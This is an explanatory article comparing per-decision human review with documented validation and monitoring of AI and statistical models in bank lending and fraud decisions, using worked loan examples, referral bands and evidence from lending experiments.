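# Human review versus documented testing and monitoring of AI in routine banking decisions

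## Routine decisions and the two ways of controlling them

A routine banking decision is a frequent, standardised decision that a bank makes about a customer or transaction under a set policy. Examples include approving a small loan, blocking a card payment that looks fraudulent, and closing an alert about possible money laundering. Banks have used statistical formulas for some of this work for decades, and they now use artificial intelligence (AI) for more of it. Pedro Machado, a member of the board through which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises banks, writes in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026) that more than 85% of large banks under European supervision use AI in some form. That figure includes coding assistants and document search, so it does not measure how many loans a machine decides, but Machado names credit risk and fraud detection among the established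 uses.

There are two broad views on how a bank should keep such decisions sound. The first is that a person must take part in each decision. The second is that the bank may let the system decide alone, as long as it tests the system before use, has independent experts review it, measures its results after launch and keeps records of all this.

### One loan application

A customer asks to borrow $3,000 through her bank's app. (The amounts and rates in this example are invented.) She enters her income, rent and debts, and the bank adds her account history and a credit bureau's record. A model built from the histories of past borrowers uses these data to estimate the probability that she will fail to repay. That estimate is her score in this example, and it is 12%.

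The bank turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a cut-off chosen by people at the bank. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $2,700 on average. Lending breaks even when 300(1 − *p*) = 2,700*p*, where *p* is the probability of default. This gives *p* = 10%, so the bank puts its cut-off there. For an applicant with a 12% probability of default, the expected result is 0.88 × 300 − 0.12 × 2,700, a loss of $60. The system therefore declines the application, and the bank sends the customer a notice.

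In the United States, the notice to a declined applicant is called an adverse action notice, and a bank needs more than a number to write one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank supervisor, has an illustrative method for rating the risk of AI uses. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), one factor in this method is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for such a notice.

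Nothing has gone wrong here, but if the model is accurate, 88 of every 100 applicants with this customer's score would have repaid. The policy is right for the group as a whole, even though most of its members would repay. Much of the dispute is about whether a reviewer who reads the files could tell which applicants those are. The reviewer would need to do only somewhat better than chance. Approving 50 of those 100 applicants at random would let in six defaulters on average. With five, the bank breaks even, and with four it earns $3,000 before it pays the reviewer. A bank has to measure whether its reviewers do that much better than chance.

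### Where a person can act, and where tests can

In the most familiar arrangement, a person acts after the model scores an application and before the bank sends the notice. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. The reviewer may see every application or only the referrals, which are cases the automated process sends for review because they meet a set condition, such as a score within two points of the cut-off. An override occurs when the reviewer reverses or alters the model's output. The known hazard of this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

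A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and this person can stop or change it. They would notice if the approval rate dropped from 60% to 35%, and could halt the system until someone found out why, but they would not open our customer's file. The OCC uses the same pair of terms. According to *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it expects the person on the loop to have the authority and practical ability to intervene. Someone who has to telephone another department to stop the system may not meet that expectation.

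People can also review a decision after it is made. An employee can re-examine a sample of closed cases, and a complaints officer can hear a customer who contests the result. Either can correct an individual case, but only after the customer has gone without the loan for a while, and the complaints officer hears only from customers who complain. How much the delay matters depends on the decision. A bank can reopen a declined loan the following week, but money it has sent to a fraudster may be gone. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC ties the degree of human involvement to the action's reversibility, its consequences and the system's autonomy.

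Testing and monitoring apply to the model rather than to individual files. They are part of what banks call model risk management, which also includes approving and documenting the models a bank relies on. Its main parts have fairly settled meanings, which three US agencies set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Validation is the critical assessment of whether a model works as intended and what its limits are. It usually comes before first use, and the bank repeats it later. For the loan model, validators might run two years of old applications through it and compare the scores with what the borrowers later did. They would also examine the choice of data and the design assumptions.

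Ongoing monitoring means repeatedly measuring, after launch, whether the model still performs as expected. Among borrowers with a score of 5%, about 5 in 100 should default. If 9 in 100 do, over several thousand loans, the model has drifted or the economy has changed, and the bank has to adjust or rebuild the model. The bank gets no such evidence about our customer, who scored 12%, because it never lent to her.

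Validation and monitoring do little good if nobody can act on the results, so the agencies also call for effective challenge, which is critical analysis by experts with the competence and independence to judge a model and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. How much validation, monitoring and challenge a model needs depends on its materiality, meaning how much depends on it and what it is used for. A model that decides half a million loan applications a year is material, while one that forecasts queues at branches probably isn't. The agencies accept that a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it and monitor its performance.

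### Three kinds of system

The loan model is a conventional predictive model. It takes a fixed set of inputs and returns an estimate, and the same inputs give the same estimate unless someone changes the model. Supervisors know this type of model well. The OCC's April bulletin on models (2026) lists examination guidance on credit scoring that dates from 1997.

Generative AI produces text or other content and may answer the same question differently each time. In the loan example, the customer might ask a generative AI chat assistant why the bank declined her. Its typical error is a fluent false statement, such as one about a fee that doesn't exist. One correct answer in a test is weak evidence that the next will be correct, which makes the validator's job harder.

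Agentic AI carries out several steps and takes actions with limited human involvement. Such a system might request the missing payslip, check it against the account, approve the loan and pay out the money. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) lists the questions this raises beyond accuracy: what authority the system has, which accounts it can reach, when it must stop and what record it leaves. A single vendor's product may combine all three kinds, according to the same article.

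An AI system's technical sophistication is a poor guide to its risk. In its November framework on "super intelligence" (the US government's current term for AI), the OCC (2026) says that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

### Supervisors, guidance and law

In the United States, the OCC supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share most of the federal supervision of state-chartered banks. The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how they treat customers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, issues recommendations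 but has no power over any bank.

Much of what these bodies publish about AI is supervisory guidance, which describes what a supervisor regards as sound practice but is not itself law. A bank that breaches a statute or regulation can face a penalty or a lawsuit, while guidance has weaker and less direct force. The Federal Reserve and its sister agencies write that failure to follow their guidance on models will not bring supervisory criticism, but that they may act on violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that skips a recommended test has therefore not broken the law by that alone, but it does break the law if it turns down applicants on grounds that fair-lending law forbids, whether a clerk or a model sorted the applicants.

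### Why volume drives the dispute

Whether a person should review every small loan application is disputed because banks receive so many. Assume that a bank receives 2,000 applications a day, that a proper review takes 10 minutes and that a reviewer has 7 productive hours a day. These inputs are assumptions, not any bank's measured figures. Reviewing every application would take 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, each day. The bank would need 48 reviewers, each reading about 42 files a day, before allowing for holidays, sickness or training.

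The number of reviewers depends heavily on how long each review takes. The bank needs 143 reviewers at 30 minutes a file but only 10 at 2 minutes, with each reviewing 210 files a day. A bank can keep a person in every decision if it makes the review short enough, and it will be under some pressure to do so. But a two-minute review encourages automation bias, which makes the reviewer's approval a weak safeguard. The OCC has warned against this kind of formality: a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject an output, and according to the National Law Review, clicking an approval button won't necessarily count as meaningful oversight.

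Card payments are even harder to review by hand. Checking a million payments a day at 10 seconds each would occupy 397 people on the same 7-hour day, while customers waited at the till. For decisions like these, a bank can realistically choose only which payments the system should send to a person and what checks apply to the rest.

High volume also increases the harm a fault in the system can do. Suppose a software update makes the loan model misread the income of 1 applicant in 100, or 20 applicants a day. If 48 reviewers shared the files, each would see one of these errors about every two or three days and might well mistake it for a typing error. A monitoring report that compared recorded incomes before and after the update could reveal the pattern within a week. But if the monitoring did not compare incomes and nobody read the files, the fault would affect 5,000 applicants in a year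 of 250 working days.

### The case for a person in each decision

The argument begins with cases that the data do not describe. Suppose our customer's income fell for four months because she was on parental leave, and she has a letter from her employer with the date of her return. The model has no input for the letter, but a reviewer can read it in a minute and see that the low income is temporary. Validation might not reveal this as a defect, because the model may be accurate on average for people whose income has recently fallen. Better testing does not solve this, since there will always be relevant facts that no one thought to turn into a data field.

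Human review also provides accountability, because someone can give the reasons for a decision and answer for them. Legal 500 makes this point about corporate lending, where the credit file is supposed to show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision. Corporate loans are few and large, so banks can easily bear the cost of reviewing them this way. It is less clear that the same reasoning applies to $3,000 loans, although the customer who needs the $3,000 may have more at stake than the company does.

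Another argument for human review is fairness to the person affected. Many people think a bank owes anyone it refuses a hearing by another human being, and some legal systems give that person a right to one in certain cases. This argument would hold even if reviewers were somewhat less accurate than models, so statistics alone will not settle whether to require human review.

International opinion has recently moved toward human review for the riskiest uses. In its final guidance of October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) called more intensive human oversight critical where AI agents do higher-risk work, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also asked firms to set triggers for when an agent must seek approval, which is much less than requiring a person to take part in every decision.

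### The case for testing and monitoring

A fixed model gives two identical applications the same score, but forty-eight reviewers will not treat them identically. Even one reviewer may not, if he reads one on Monday morning and the other late on Friday. This inconsistency is itself unfair to customers, and it is hard to detect because each decision looks reasonable by itself.

Testing and monitoring have their largest advantage over human review in measurement. A bank can run 100,000 old applications through a model overnight, count the errors, break them down by age or region, change one input and run them again. It can't do this with a reviewer, though it can compare reviewers' decisions with later repayments, slowly and on far fewer cases. Testing and monitoring also scale better, because a validation that works for 2,000 applications a day works nearly as well for 20,000, while a review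 team would have to grow tenfold.

Defenders of this view also address accountability. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a Risk.net article, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider human checks of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI, and want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. A manager responsible for the loan system can be asked about all 500,000 decisions in a year, while a reviewer can answer only for his own. This works only if such a manager exists, and Machado reports that supervisors keep finding responsibility split between IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions, with no clear framework for who is responsible for what.

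The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies rely on validation, but they concede that even rigorous validation can leave material risk.

People choose the data for the loan model, set the 10% cut-off, validate the model, watch its results and decide when to withdraw it. The disagreement is about where they should spend their time, and is not a contest between people and machines. A reviewer who reads the employer's letter corrects one decision, while a validator who notices that the model handles parental leave badly can correct every such decision from then on. But the validator can do this only if the problem shows up in the data he examines, and the correction comes too late for the customer whom the bank has already refused.

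## Human review before a decision takes effect

A bank that wants a person to review each decision has to hold back the model's answer until an employee has read the file. Whether the review corrects errors depends on what the employee can see, how much time they have, and what happens when they disagree with the answer.

### What the reviewer sees, changes and records

Suppose the refused customer's application goes to a reviewer before the bank sends the notice. His screen shows her application, the score of 12% and the proposed refusal. It may also show what pushed the score up. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe one such screen in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They built it for an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It gave each applicant an overall grade and put plus or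 minus signs beside income, age, education and the other entries to show how each had affected the grade. With a screen like that, the reviewer can tell that four months of low income led to the proposed refusal. But unless the bank has given the customer somewhere to upload her employer's letter, he has only the information the model used and can't tell that she was on parental leave.

In the ten minutes assumed earlier, a reviewer can read the letter, compare it with the account and perhaps ring the employer, but two minutes is only enough to check that the customer has filled in every box. Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says reviewers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in the university notice *Green*). Fatigue probably makes reviews even less thorough late in a shift. A bank can check its records for this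 by comparing how often reviewers disagree with the model in the first and last hours of the day.

What the reviewer may change also matters. He might be able to reverse the refusal, offer a smaller loan, ask for another document or only pass the file to a superior. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied companies that pay a credit-scoring service to recommend how much credit to give each business customer. Some employees at these companies had to follow the recommendation strictly, some could depart from it a little, and others needed senior management's approval to do so. If a reviewer can agree with one click but needs a manager's signature to disagree, he will probably agree more often than the files warrant.

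The scoring service also did not save the changes that employees made on screen, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, had better records because the loan officers at the company they studied wrote comments. According to a discussant's slides on *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the comments covered subjects such as business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of a lawsuit or of uneven cash flow. To find out later whether overrides were any good, a bank needs to keep at least the model's proposal, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any difference.

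Details like these determine whether a reviewer's approval is only nominal, which is the problem the OCC warns about. Even an experienced credit officer can't help the customer if he has ten minutes and no letter, or if he has the letter but no power to approve. A reviewer with the expertise, information, time and authority to do the job still has a reason to find merit in weak files if his bonus depends on how many loans he approves. The bank can expose inconsistency between reviewers by giving two of them the same files.

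### When review removes more errors than it adds

A reviewer can also turn a right decision into a wrong one, so whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, *s* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer reverses. A decision counts as wrong here if the bank would change it on learning all the relevant facts.

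Out of *N* decisions, the model gets *eN* wrong, and the reviewer corrects *esN* of them. The model gets (1 − *e*)*N* right, and the reviewer spoils (1 − *e*)*fN* of those. After the review, the number of wrong decisions is *eN* − *esN* + (1 − *e*)*fN*. This is smaller than *eN* only if

*e·s* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

With *e* = 2%, *s* = 50% and *f* = 3%, the model gets 200 of 10,000 applications wrong and 9,800 right. The reviewer corrects 100 of the 200 and wrongly changes 294 of the 9,800, so the bank ends up with 394 wrong decisions, almost twice as many as without him. He catches half of the errors and leaves 97% of the right decisions alone, so he isn't obviously bad at his job. But even if he caught all 200 errors, the 294 he adds would leave the bank with more wrong decisions than the model alone. This is because the model makes 49 right decisions for each wrong one, so he has far more chances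 to introduce an error than to correct one.

The table shows how careful a reviewer has to be if he corrects half of the model's errors.

| Model decisions that are wrong (*e*) | Review reduces errors only if *f* is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 12.5% |

Review has the best prospects where the model is often wrong, which is the reasoning behind sending only some cases to a person.

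Automation bias lowers both *s* and *f*. If a reviewer accepts every model decision, both are zero, and the bank pays his salary without correcting any errors. A reviewer who distrusts the model and overrules it freely raises both. A bank therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they override the model. It would do better to mix in files whose right answer it already knows, and to count separately the errors reviewers catch and the correct decisions they wrongly overturn.

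### When the errors have different costs

The count above gives a bad loan and a lost customer equal weight, but they cost the bank different amounts. If correcting one of the model's errors saves *c* on average, and overturning a correct decision costs *k*, review is worthwhile when *e·s·c* > (1 − *e*)·*f·k*, ignoring the reviewer's pay. With the numbers above, *c* has to be more than 2.94 times *k*.

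In the invented loan example from earlier, the bank loses $2,700 on a default and gains $300 on a repaid loan. If all 100 corrections stop loans that would have defaulted, and all 294 spoiled decisions turn away borrowers who would have repaid, the bank saves $270,000 and forgoes $88,200. It is $181,800 better off before the cost of review, even though it makes almost twice as many mistakes. Reviewing 10,000 files for ten minutes each takes about 1,667 hours and costs about $67,000 at $40 an hour, so the review still pays for itself.

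But that gain disappears, even before counting reviewers' wages, if just 76 of the 294 spoiled decisions let in bad loans instead of turning away good borrowers. In the opposite case, where the reviewer rescues 100 good borrowers and lets in 294 bad ones, the bank loses $763,800. These figures also leave out the customer's loss, which may be far more than $300 if she can't repair the car she drives to work. If a wrongful refusal is counted as a loss of more than about $918, review causes a net loss even in the favourable case.

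Unweighted counting can also make a reviewer look better than he is. The reviewer in the earlier case approves at random 50 of the 100 applicants with a 12% score. On average, hindsight shows that he has corrected 44 decisions and spoiled 6, so he easily passes the unweighted test but loses the bank $3,000. A bank that rewards reviewers for their number of "correct" decisions could therefore reward random approvals.

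### How readily reviewers follow the machine

Automation bias can make a reviewer miss a problem because the system raised no flag, or accept a recommendation that the file contradicts. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. This suggests that bank staff may not outgrow automation bias with practice. The researchers also cite studies in which human oversight failed to prevent discriminatory decisions in policing, medicine and sentencing.

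The JRC experiment is closer to banking. Gaudeul and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. To imitate a loan, they gave each applicant 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and let the applicant decide how much to send back. For the hiring half of the study, applicants added up numbers against the clock. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy in the banking task from 91.7% to 84.5%.

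In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair model and a third with the generic one. The researchers told participants that the fair model minimised the effect of gender and nationality, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed better.

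Participants paid little attention to the advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. The advice still affected whom they chose. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they picked up its bias and discriminated against women and against Italians.

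Gaudeul and colleagues call the pattern algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The setting was artificial, with small stakes and borrowers who were playing a game, so the 55% shouldn't be read as a forecast for a real credit department. Still, the study suggests that a warning on the screen is not enough to make a reviewer correct a biased model.

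How a bank instructs its reviewers may matter more. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview with Tian Lu of Arizona State University, describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. In the terms used above, the encouragement must have raised *s* enough to outweigh any rise in *f*. The same instruction may not help elsewhere, because staff who already distrust the model, as the JRC's participants seem to have done, may need the opposite advice.

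### Experiments with real loans

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied a large car lender that randomly assigned 140,000 applications either to an algorithm or to human underwriters, the employees who assess and approve loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often, which means that if 10 in 100 of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, about 9.3 in 100 of the algorithm's did. The algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates, so some of the lender's gain may have come from charging borrowers more.

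The published version of *Rise of the Machines* (2024) reports that machines and people performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but that people did worse on risky and complex ones. People also did worse around approval thresholds where an underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. The paper's own slides cite earlier research in which loan officers had incentives to manipulate an applicant's figures to get the loan approved. In discussion slides also titled *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) asks how much of the machine's advantage comes from better incentives and how much from better processing of information. The distinction matters because a bank can change how it pays its staff but can't do much about how many variables a person can weigh at once.

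The car-loan experiment compares replacing people with keeping them. It doesn't test the arrangement in dispute here, in which a person starts from a model's proposal and may change it. Costello and colleagues come closer to testing that. They studied suppliers that give business customers trade credit, which lets customers take goods now and pay later. A scoring service's neural network recommended a credit line for each customer. On 30 November 2018, the service gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, an on-screen slider to raise or lower the credit line based on their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommended number. The sample had 428 suppliers and close to 500,000 borrowers, and no supplier knew it was in an experiment.

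Suppliers with the slider increased their deviations from the model's recommendations by 18% more than the control group did. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, their payment defaults fell by 13% more than the control group's. The main measure of default was the share of a current balance that slipped to between 1 and 30 days late, which Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, more accurately calls delinquency. But loans with the slider were also less likely to end up with a collection agency.

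Most of the improvement came from private companies with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private companies with a social media presence, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that people help when they have information that is unavailable to the model. Where several suppliers competed for the same borrower, suppliers with the slider had worse payment results than the control group. They also won more orders overall, so they may have knowingly accepted some risk in exchange for sales. A person could weigh the risk of late payment against new business, which the model was not trained to do.

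These results warrant caution. The researchers did not register their subgroups in advance, although they based them on earlier theory and later checked them with a machine-learning method. Two months is a short time in lending. Anna Costello, a co-author, sat on the scoring company's advisory board. The control group could still depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Applying the results to $3,000 loans is a larger problem. A supplier may visit a customer's premises and take its orders every month, but a reviewer who sees an app user's file for the first time has no such knowledge unless the bank collects it from the user.

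Newer evidence from small-business lending supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese company that lends several hundred thousand yuan at a time. According to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made all of its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions using the model's recommendations. Chen and colleagues find that officers add more profit beyond what the model's recommendations achieve when they use more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit a standard data field, and less when their interests conflict with the company's. One company's decision to bring people back is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

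In a paper on car lending, Sarah Khoei raises the related question of why many lenders still depend mainly on people if automated underwriting is more profitable. One possible answer is that people are a form of insurance. A model learns from past loans, and a shock such as a pandemic can suddenly make those loans a poor guide, so that *e* in the formula jumps. A reviewer who did more harm than good when the model was wrong 2% of the time may be well worth having when it is wrong 10% of the time. But the bank would have to employ the reviewer, and keep him in practice, before the shock arrives.

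The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments in which researchers measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. MIT Sloan's account of the paper lists as exceptions tasks in which people outperform the AI and tasks that involve creating content. Approving a standard loan doesn't involve creating content, and the car-loan experiment suggests that people don't outperform a good model at it. The average is a reason to doubt that adding a reviewer helps by default, but it covers very different tasks and systems, in studies from January 2020 to June 2023, so it can't show that a particular bank's reviewers do harm.

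### Ben Green's argument and the replies to it

The best-known case against relying on human review is Green (2021), *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that they share an assumption nobody has properly examined, that people can do this. The research he reviews suggests that they mostly can't, because they defer to the algorithm when it is wrong or override it when it is right. His second, more political objection is that requiring oversight people can't provide makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the employee who approved the decision gets the blame instead of the people who chose and built the system.

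Green argues that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. A defender of testing and monitoring can use Green's evidence against reviewers, but Green does not conclude that the algorithm should decide alone. On his view, a bank with poor reviewers and a doubtful model may have to give up the model. Government decisions also differ from bank loans, because a borrower can usually try another lender, while someone who needs a welfare benefit has only one government to ask. But Green's argument about misplaced blame is easy to apply to a bank with 48 reviewers and a manager who never looks at the model.

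A bank could try to improve human review by changing what reviewers see on their screens. Green doubts that explanations of the model's output help reviewers much, and the evidence so far supports him. The JRC's participants saw how each characteristic had affected the grade, and still followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Cognitive forcing is a more promising design. It makes reviewers think before they can rely on the model, for instance by having them record their own decision before they see the model's. This guards against deference, but reviewers then have to assess every file from scratch, so the two-minute review is no longer possible.

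Others reply that reviewers know things the model doesn't. The lending experiments support Green's critics on this point, because suppliers with a slider reduced late payments among the borrowers about whom the model had little information. A case study of credit lending by HIIG, a German research institute, also concludes that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. But this argument applies only to reviewers who have extra information. It justifies letting the customer upload her employer's letter and having a person read it, but not having a person recheck the same six data fields.

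Training is the third common reply, and Green thinks its effects are limited too. The JRC's participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. In lending, such feedback is slow and one-sided, because a reviewer will eventually learn that a loan he approved went bad but will never learn that an applicant he refused would have repaid. Reviewers who relied on this feedback alone would learn to refuse too many people. Planted files with known answers would give them faster and more balanced feedback.

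The researchers in The Parliament Magazine accept much of the evidence against human oversight but draw a milder conclusion than Green does. They point out that oversight sometimes works, as when child welfare experts in Britain corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. Because it works in some places and fails in others, they want the law to require that it be tested. For a bank, this would mean estimating *e*, *s* and *f* for its own reviewers and model before claiming that the review protects anyone.

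Some of the case for human review, such as the applicant's claim to a hearing, would still hold after a bad result in such a test. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness alongside the absence of discrimination, but the formula has no term for accountability or empathy. However, a customer gets a real hearing only if the reviewer has time to read her letter and the authority to change the decision.

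## Sending only some cases to a person

A bank can also set two thresholds and have people review only the cases between them. In the invented loan example, it might approve every applicant with a score below 8%, decline every applicant above 12% and send the rest to a reviewer. The customer with the 12% score falls just inside this band, so someone reads her employer's letter, while an applicant at 13% is refused automatically. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for banks and examiners, describes banks that already did this, sending applicants with scores from 190 to 210 to an analyst. On that scale, a higher score meant a safer borrower, the reverse of the loan example.

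The band sits around the cut-off because weak evidence can change a decision there. At a 12% risk of default, the odds are 12 to 88, and they must fall to 10 to 90 to reach the 10% cut-off. A letter like the customer's is enough if such letters are about 1.2 times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default. For an applicant at 30%, such letters would have to be 3.9 times as common, and there are probably few documents in a small loan file that are that informative.

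### What triggers a referral

Some files need human review even when the score is far from the cut-off. If an applicant enters an income of $4,000 a month but her account shows $2,600, the model may still return a score of 3%. The bank therefore needs a separate rule that sends files with missing or conflicting data to a person, whatever the score.

Banks also commonly send large loans to a person. Correcting an error on a $30,000 loan saves about ten times as much as on a $3,000 loan, but changing a right decision to a wrong one also costs about ten times as much. By the break-even formula for human review, a reviewer who does harm on small loans would therefore do harm on large ones too if he reviewed them the same way. But his time costs less relative to the size of a large loan, so the bank can afford to have him spend an hour on the file and call the employer. This extra care may make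 the review worthwhile.

A case may need a person when the customer shows signs of vulnerability, such as mentioning a recent bereavement. This holds even when the model is right about the risk, because the customer may need advice or more time to pay. Sending a case to a person when the customer asks serves her claim to a hearing, but it is a poor way to find the model's mistakes, since a customer who doesn't know what went wrong has no reason to ask.

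How many cases a bank should send to a person also depends on the type of decision. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, one official at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, says people should check the results of AI credit assessments. A colleague accepts a high degree of automation in identity checks and fraud detection, as long as there is at least a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the system. Both were speaking to a journalist, so their comments don't have the force of rules.

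### Fitting the band to the staff

A wider band takes more staff time. Suppose the band from 8% to 12%, together with the other triggers, catches 6% of the bank's 2,000 daily applications. At ten minutes each, those 120 files take 20 hours a day, which three reviewers can manage. If the bank widens the band to 5–15% and catches 15% of applications, it needs eight reviewers. Reading every application would take 48 reviewers.

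These are averages, and some days are much busier. *FiFAR* (2023), which presents a dataset for testing ways to divide fraud cases between software and analysts, therefore limits staff capacity for each batch of cases, such as a day's, rather than for the whole month. Three reviewers can read 126 files a day, but 180 may arrive on the Monday after a holiday. The bank can then let 54 customers wait, pay overtime or narrow the band for the day. If it narrows the band, an applicant at 12% gets a human reviewer on Tuesday but not on Monday, and the bank has no good reason to give her for the difference.

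The bank also has to decide which reviewer gets which case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a fraud analyst who is better than all her colleagues. Software that sends each case to the person most likely to get it right would send her everything, but the team does better if she takes only the cases where the others are most likely to err. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) propose a method for assigning cases in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. It estimates how likely each analyst is to get each case wrong, then assigns cases to minimize the total cost of errors within the workload limits. They work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and tested the method on teams of nine simulated analysts. It may work less well with real analysts, who get tired and change their habits.

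### The 10,000 applications again

In the earlier example, a reviewer who read all 10,000 applications caught half of the model's 200 errors but changed 3% of its right decisions to wrong ones. Suppose he now reads only the 500 applications about which the model is least certain, and these include 100 of the 200 errors. At the same rates, he corrects 50 errors and makes 12 of the 400 right decisions wrong. The bank ends up with 162 wrong decisions and pays for about 83 hours of review instead of 1,667.

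| Applications reviewed | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| The 500 least certain | 50 | 12 | 162 |
| 500 at random | 5 | 15 | 210 |
| All 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 394 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing the right files. The choice doesn't have to be very good, because he reduces the total number of errors as long as the 500 files contain at least 29 errors.

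The assumption of equal skill may be too generous, because files that are hard for the model may also be hard for the reviewer. If he catches only 30% of the errors in the band and wrongly changes 8% of the right decisions, he corrects 30 errors and introduces 32, so the gain disappears. People did worse than the algorithm on the risky and complex car loans that Jansen and colleagues studied, which are the sort a bank tends to refer to a person. However, in the trade-credit experiment by Costello and colleagues, human discretion helped with little-known borrowers.

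A bank should therefore refer the cases that a person is likely to decide better than the model. The model's uncertainty is only a rough guide to which cases these are. In a more direct approach, which researchers call learning to defer, the software learns from past cases which kinds people get right more often than the model does, and sends those to a person. This requires records of how reviewers decided and whether they were right, which many banks may not have.

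### Errors outside the band

The other 100 errors are among the 9,500 applications that nobody reads, so even a perfect reviewer would not catch them. They include cases where the model is confident but wrong, such as a fraudster who applies with a stolen identity and a spotless credit record. If the customer on parental leave had scored 25% instead of 12%, her refusal would be among them too.

The band also depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match what happens. A model can rank borrowers correctly and still be badly calibrated. The OCC bulletin describes a model built on data with 60 good accounts for each bad one at a score of 200. Among the bank's later borrowers, there were only 30 good accounts for each bad one at that score. The model still counted as a valid predictor of risk because higher scores still meant safer borrowers, but the risk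 at a score of 200 had roughly doubled.

Suppose the odds of default double in this way at every score in the loan example. An applicant with a score of 8% now has a true risk of about 15%, and one with a score of 12% has a true risk of about 21%. A reviewer could be most useful for applicants whose true risk is 10%, but their scores are about 5.3%, so the bank approves them automatically. It also approves everyone with a score between 5.3% and 8%, at an expected loss. Its reviewers spend their time on applications that they should mostly refuse. According to the OCC bulletin, a bank may need 18 to 24 months to see how creditworthy its new borrowers are, so the band could be in the wrong place for a long time.

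To find confident errors, a bank has to send some cases to a person at random. The main purpose of this review is to measure the error rate. A random 500 of the 9,500 automatic decisions would contain about five errors, too few to justify the review for the corrections alone, but a sample with 25 errors would show that the automatic decisions were much worse than the bank believed. Reviewers need more than the usual ten minutes for each of these files, because a reviewer who wrongly reverses 3% of right decisions would report about 15 false errors in the sample, three times the number of real ones.

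### Learning from overrides

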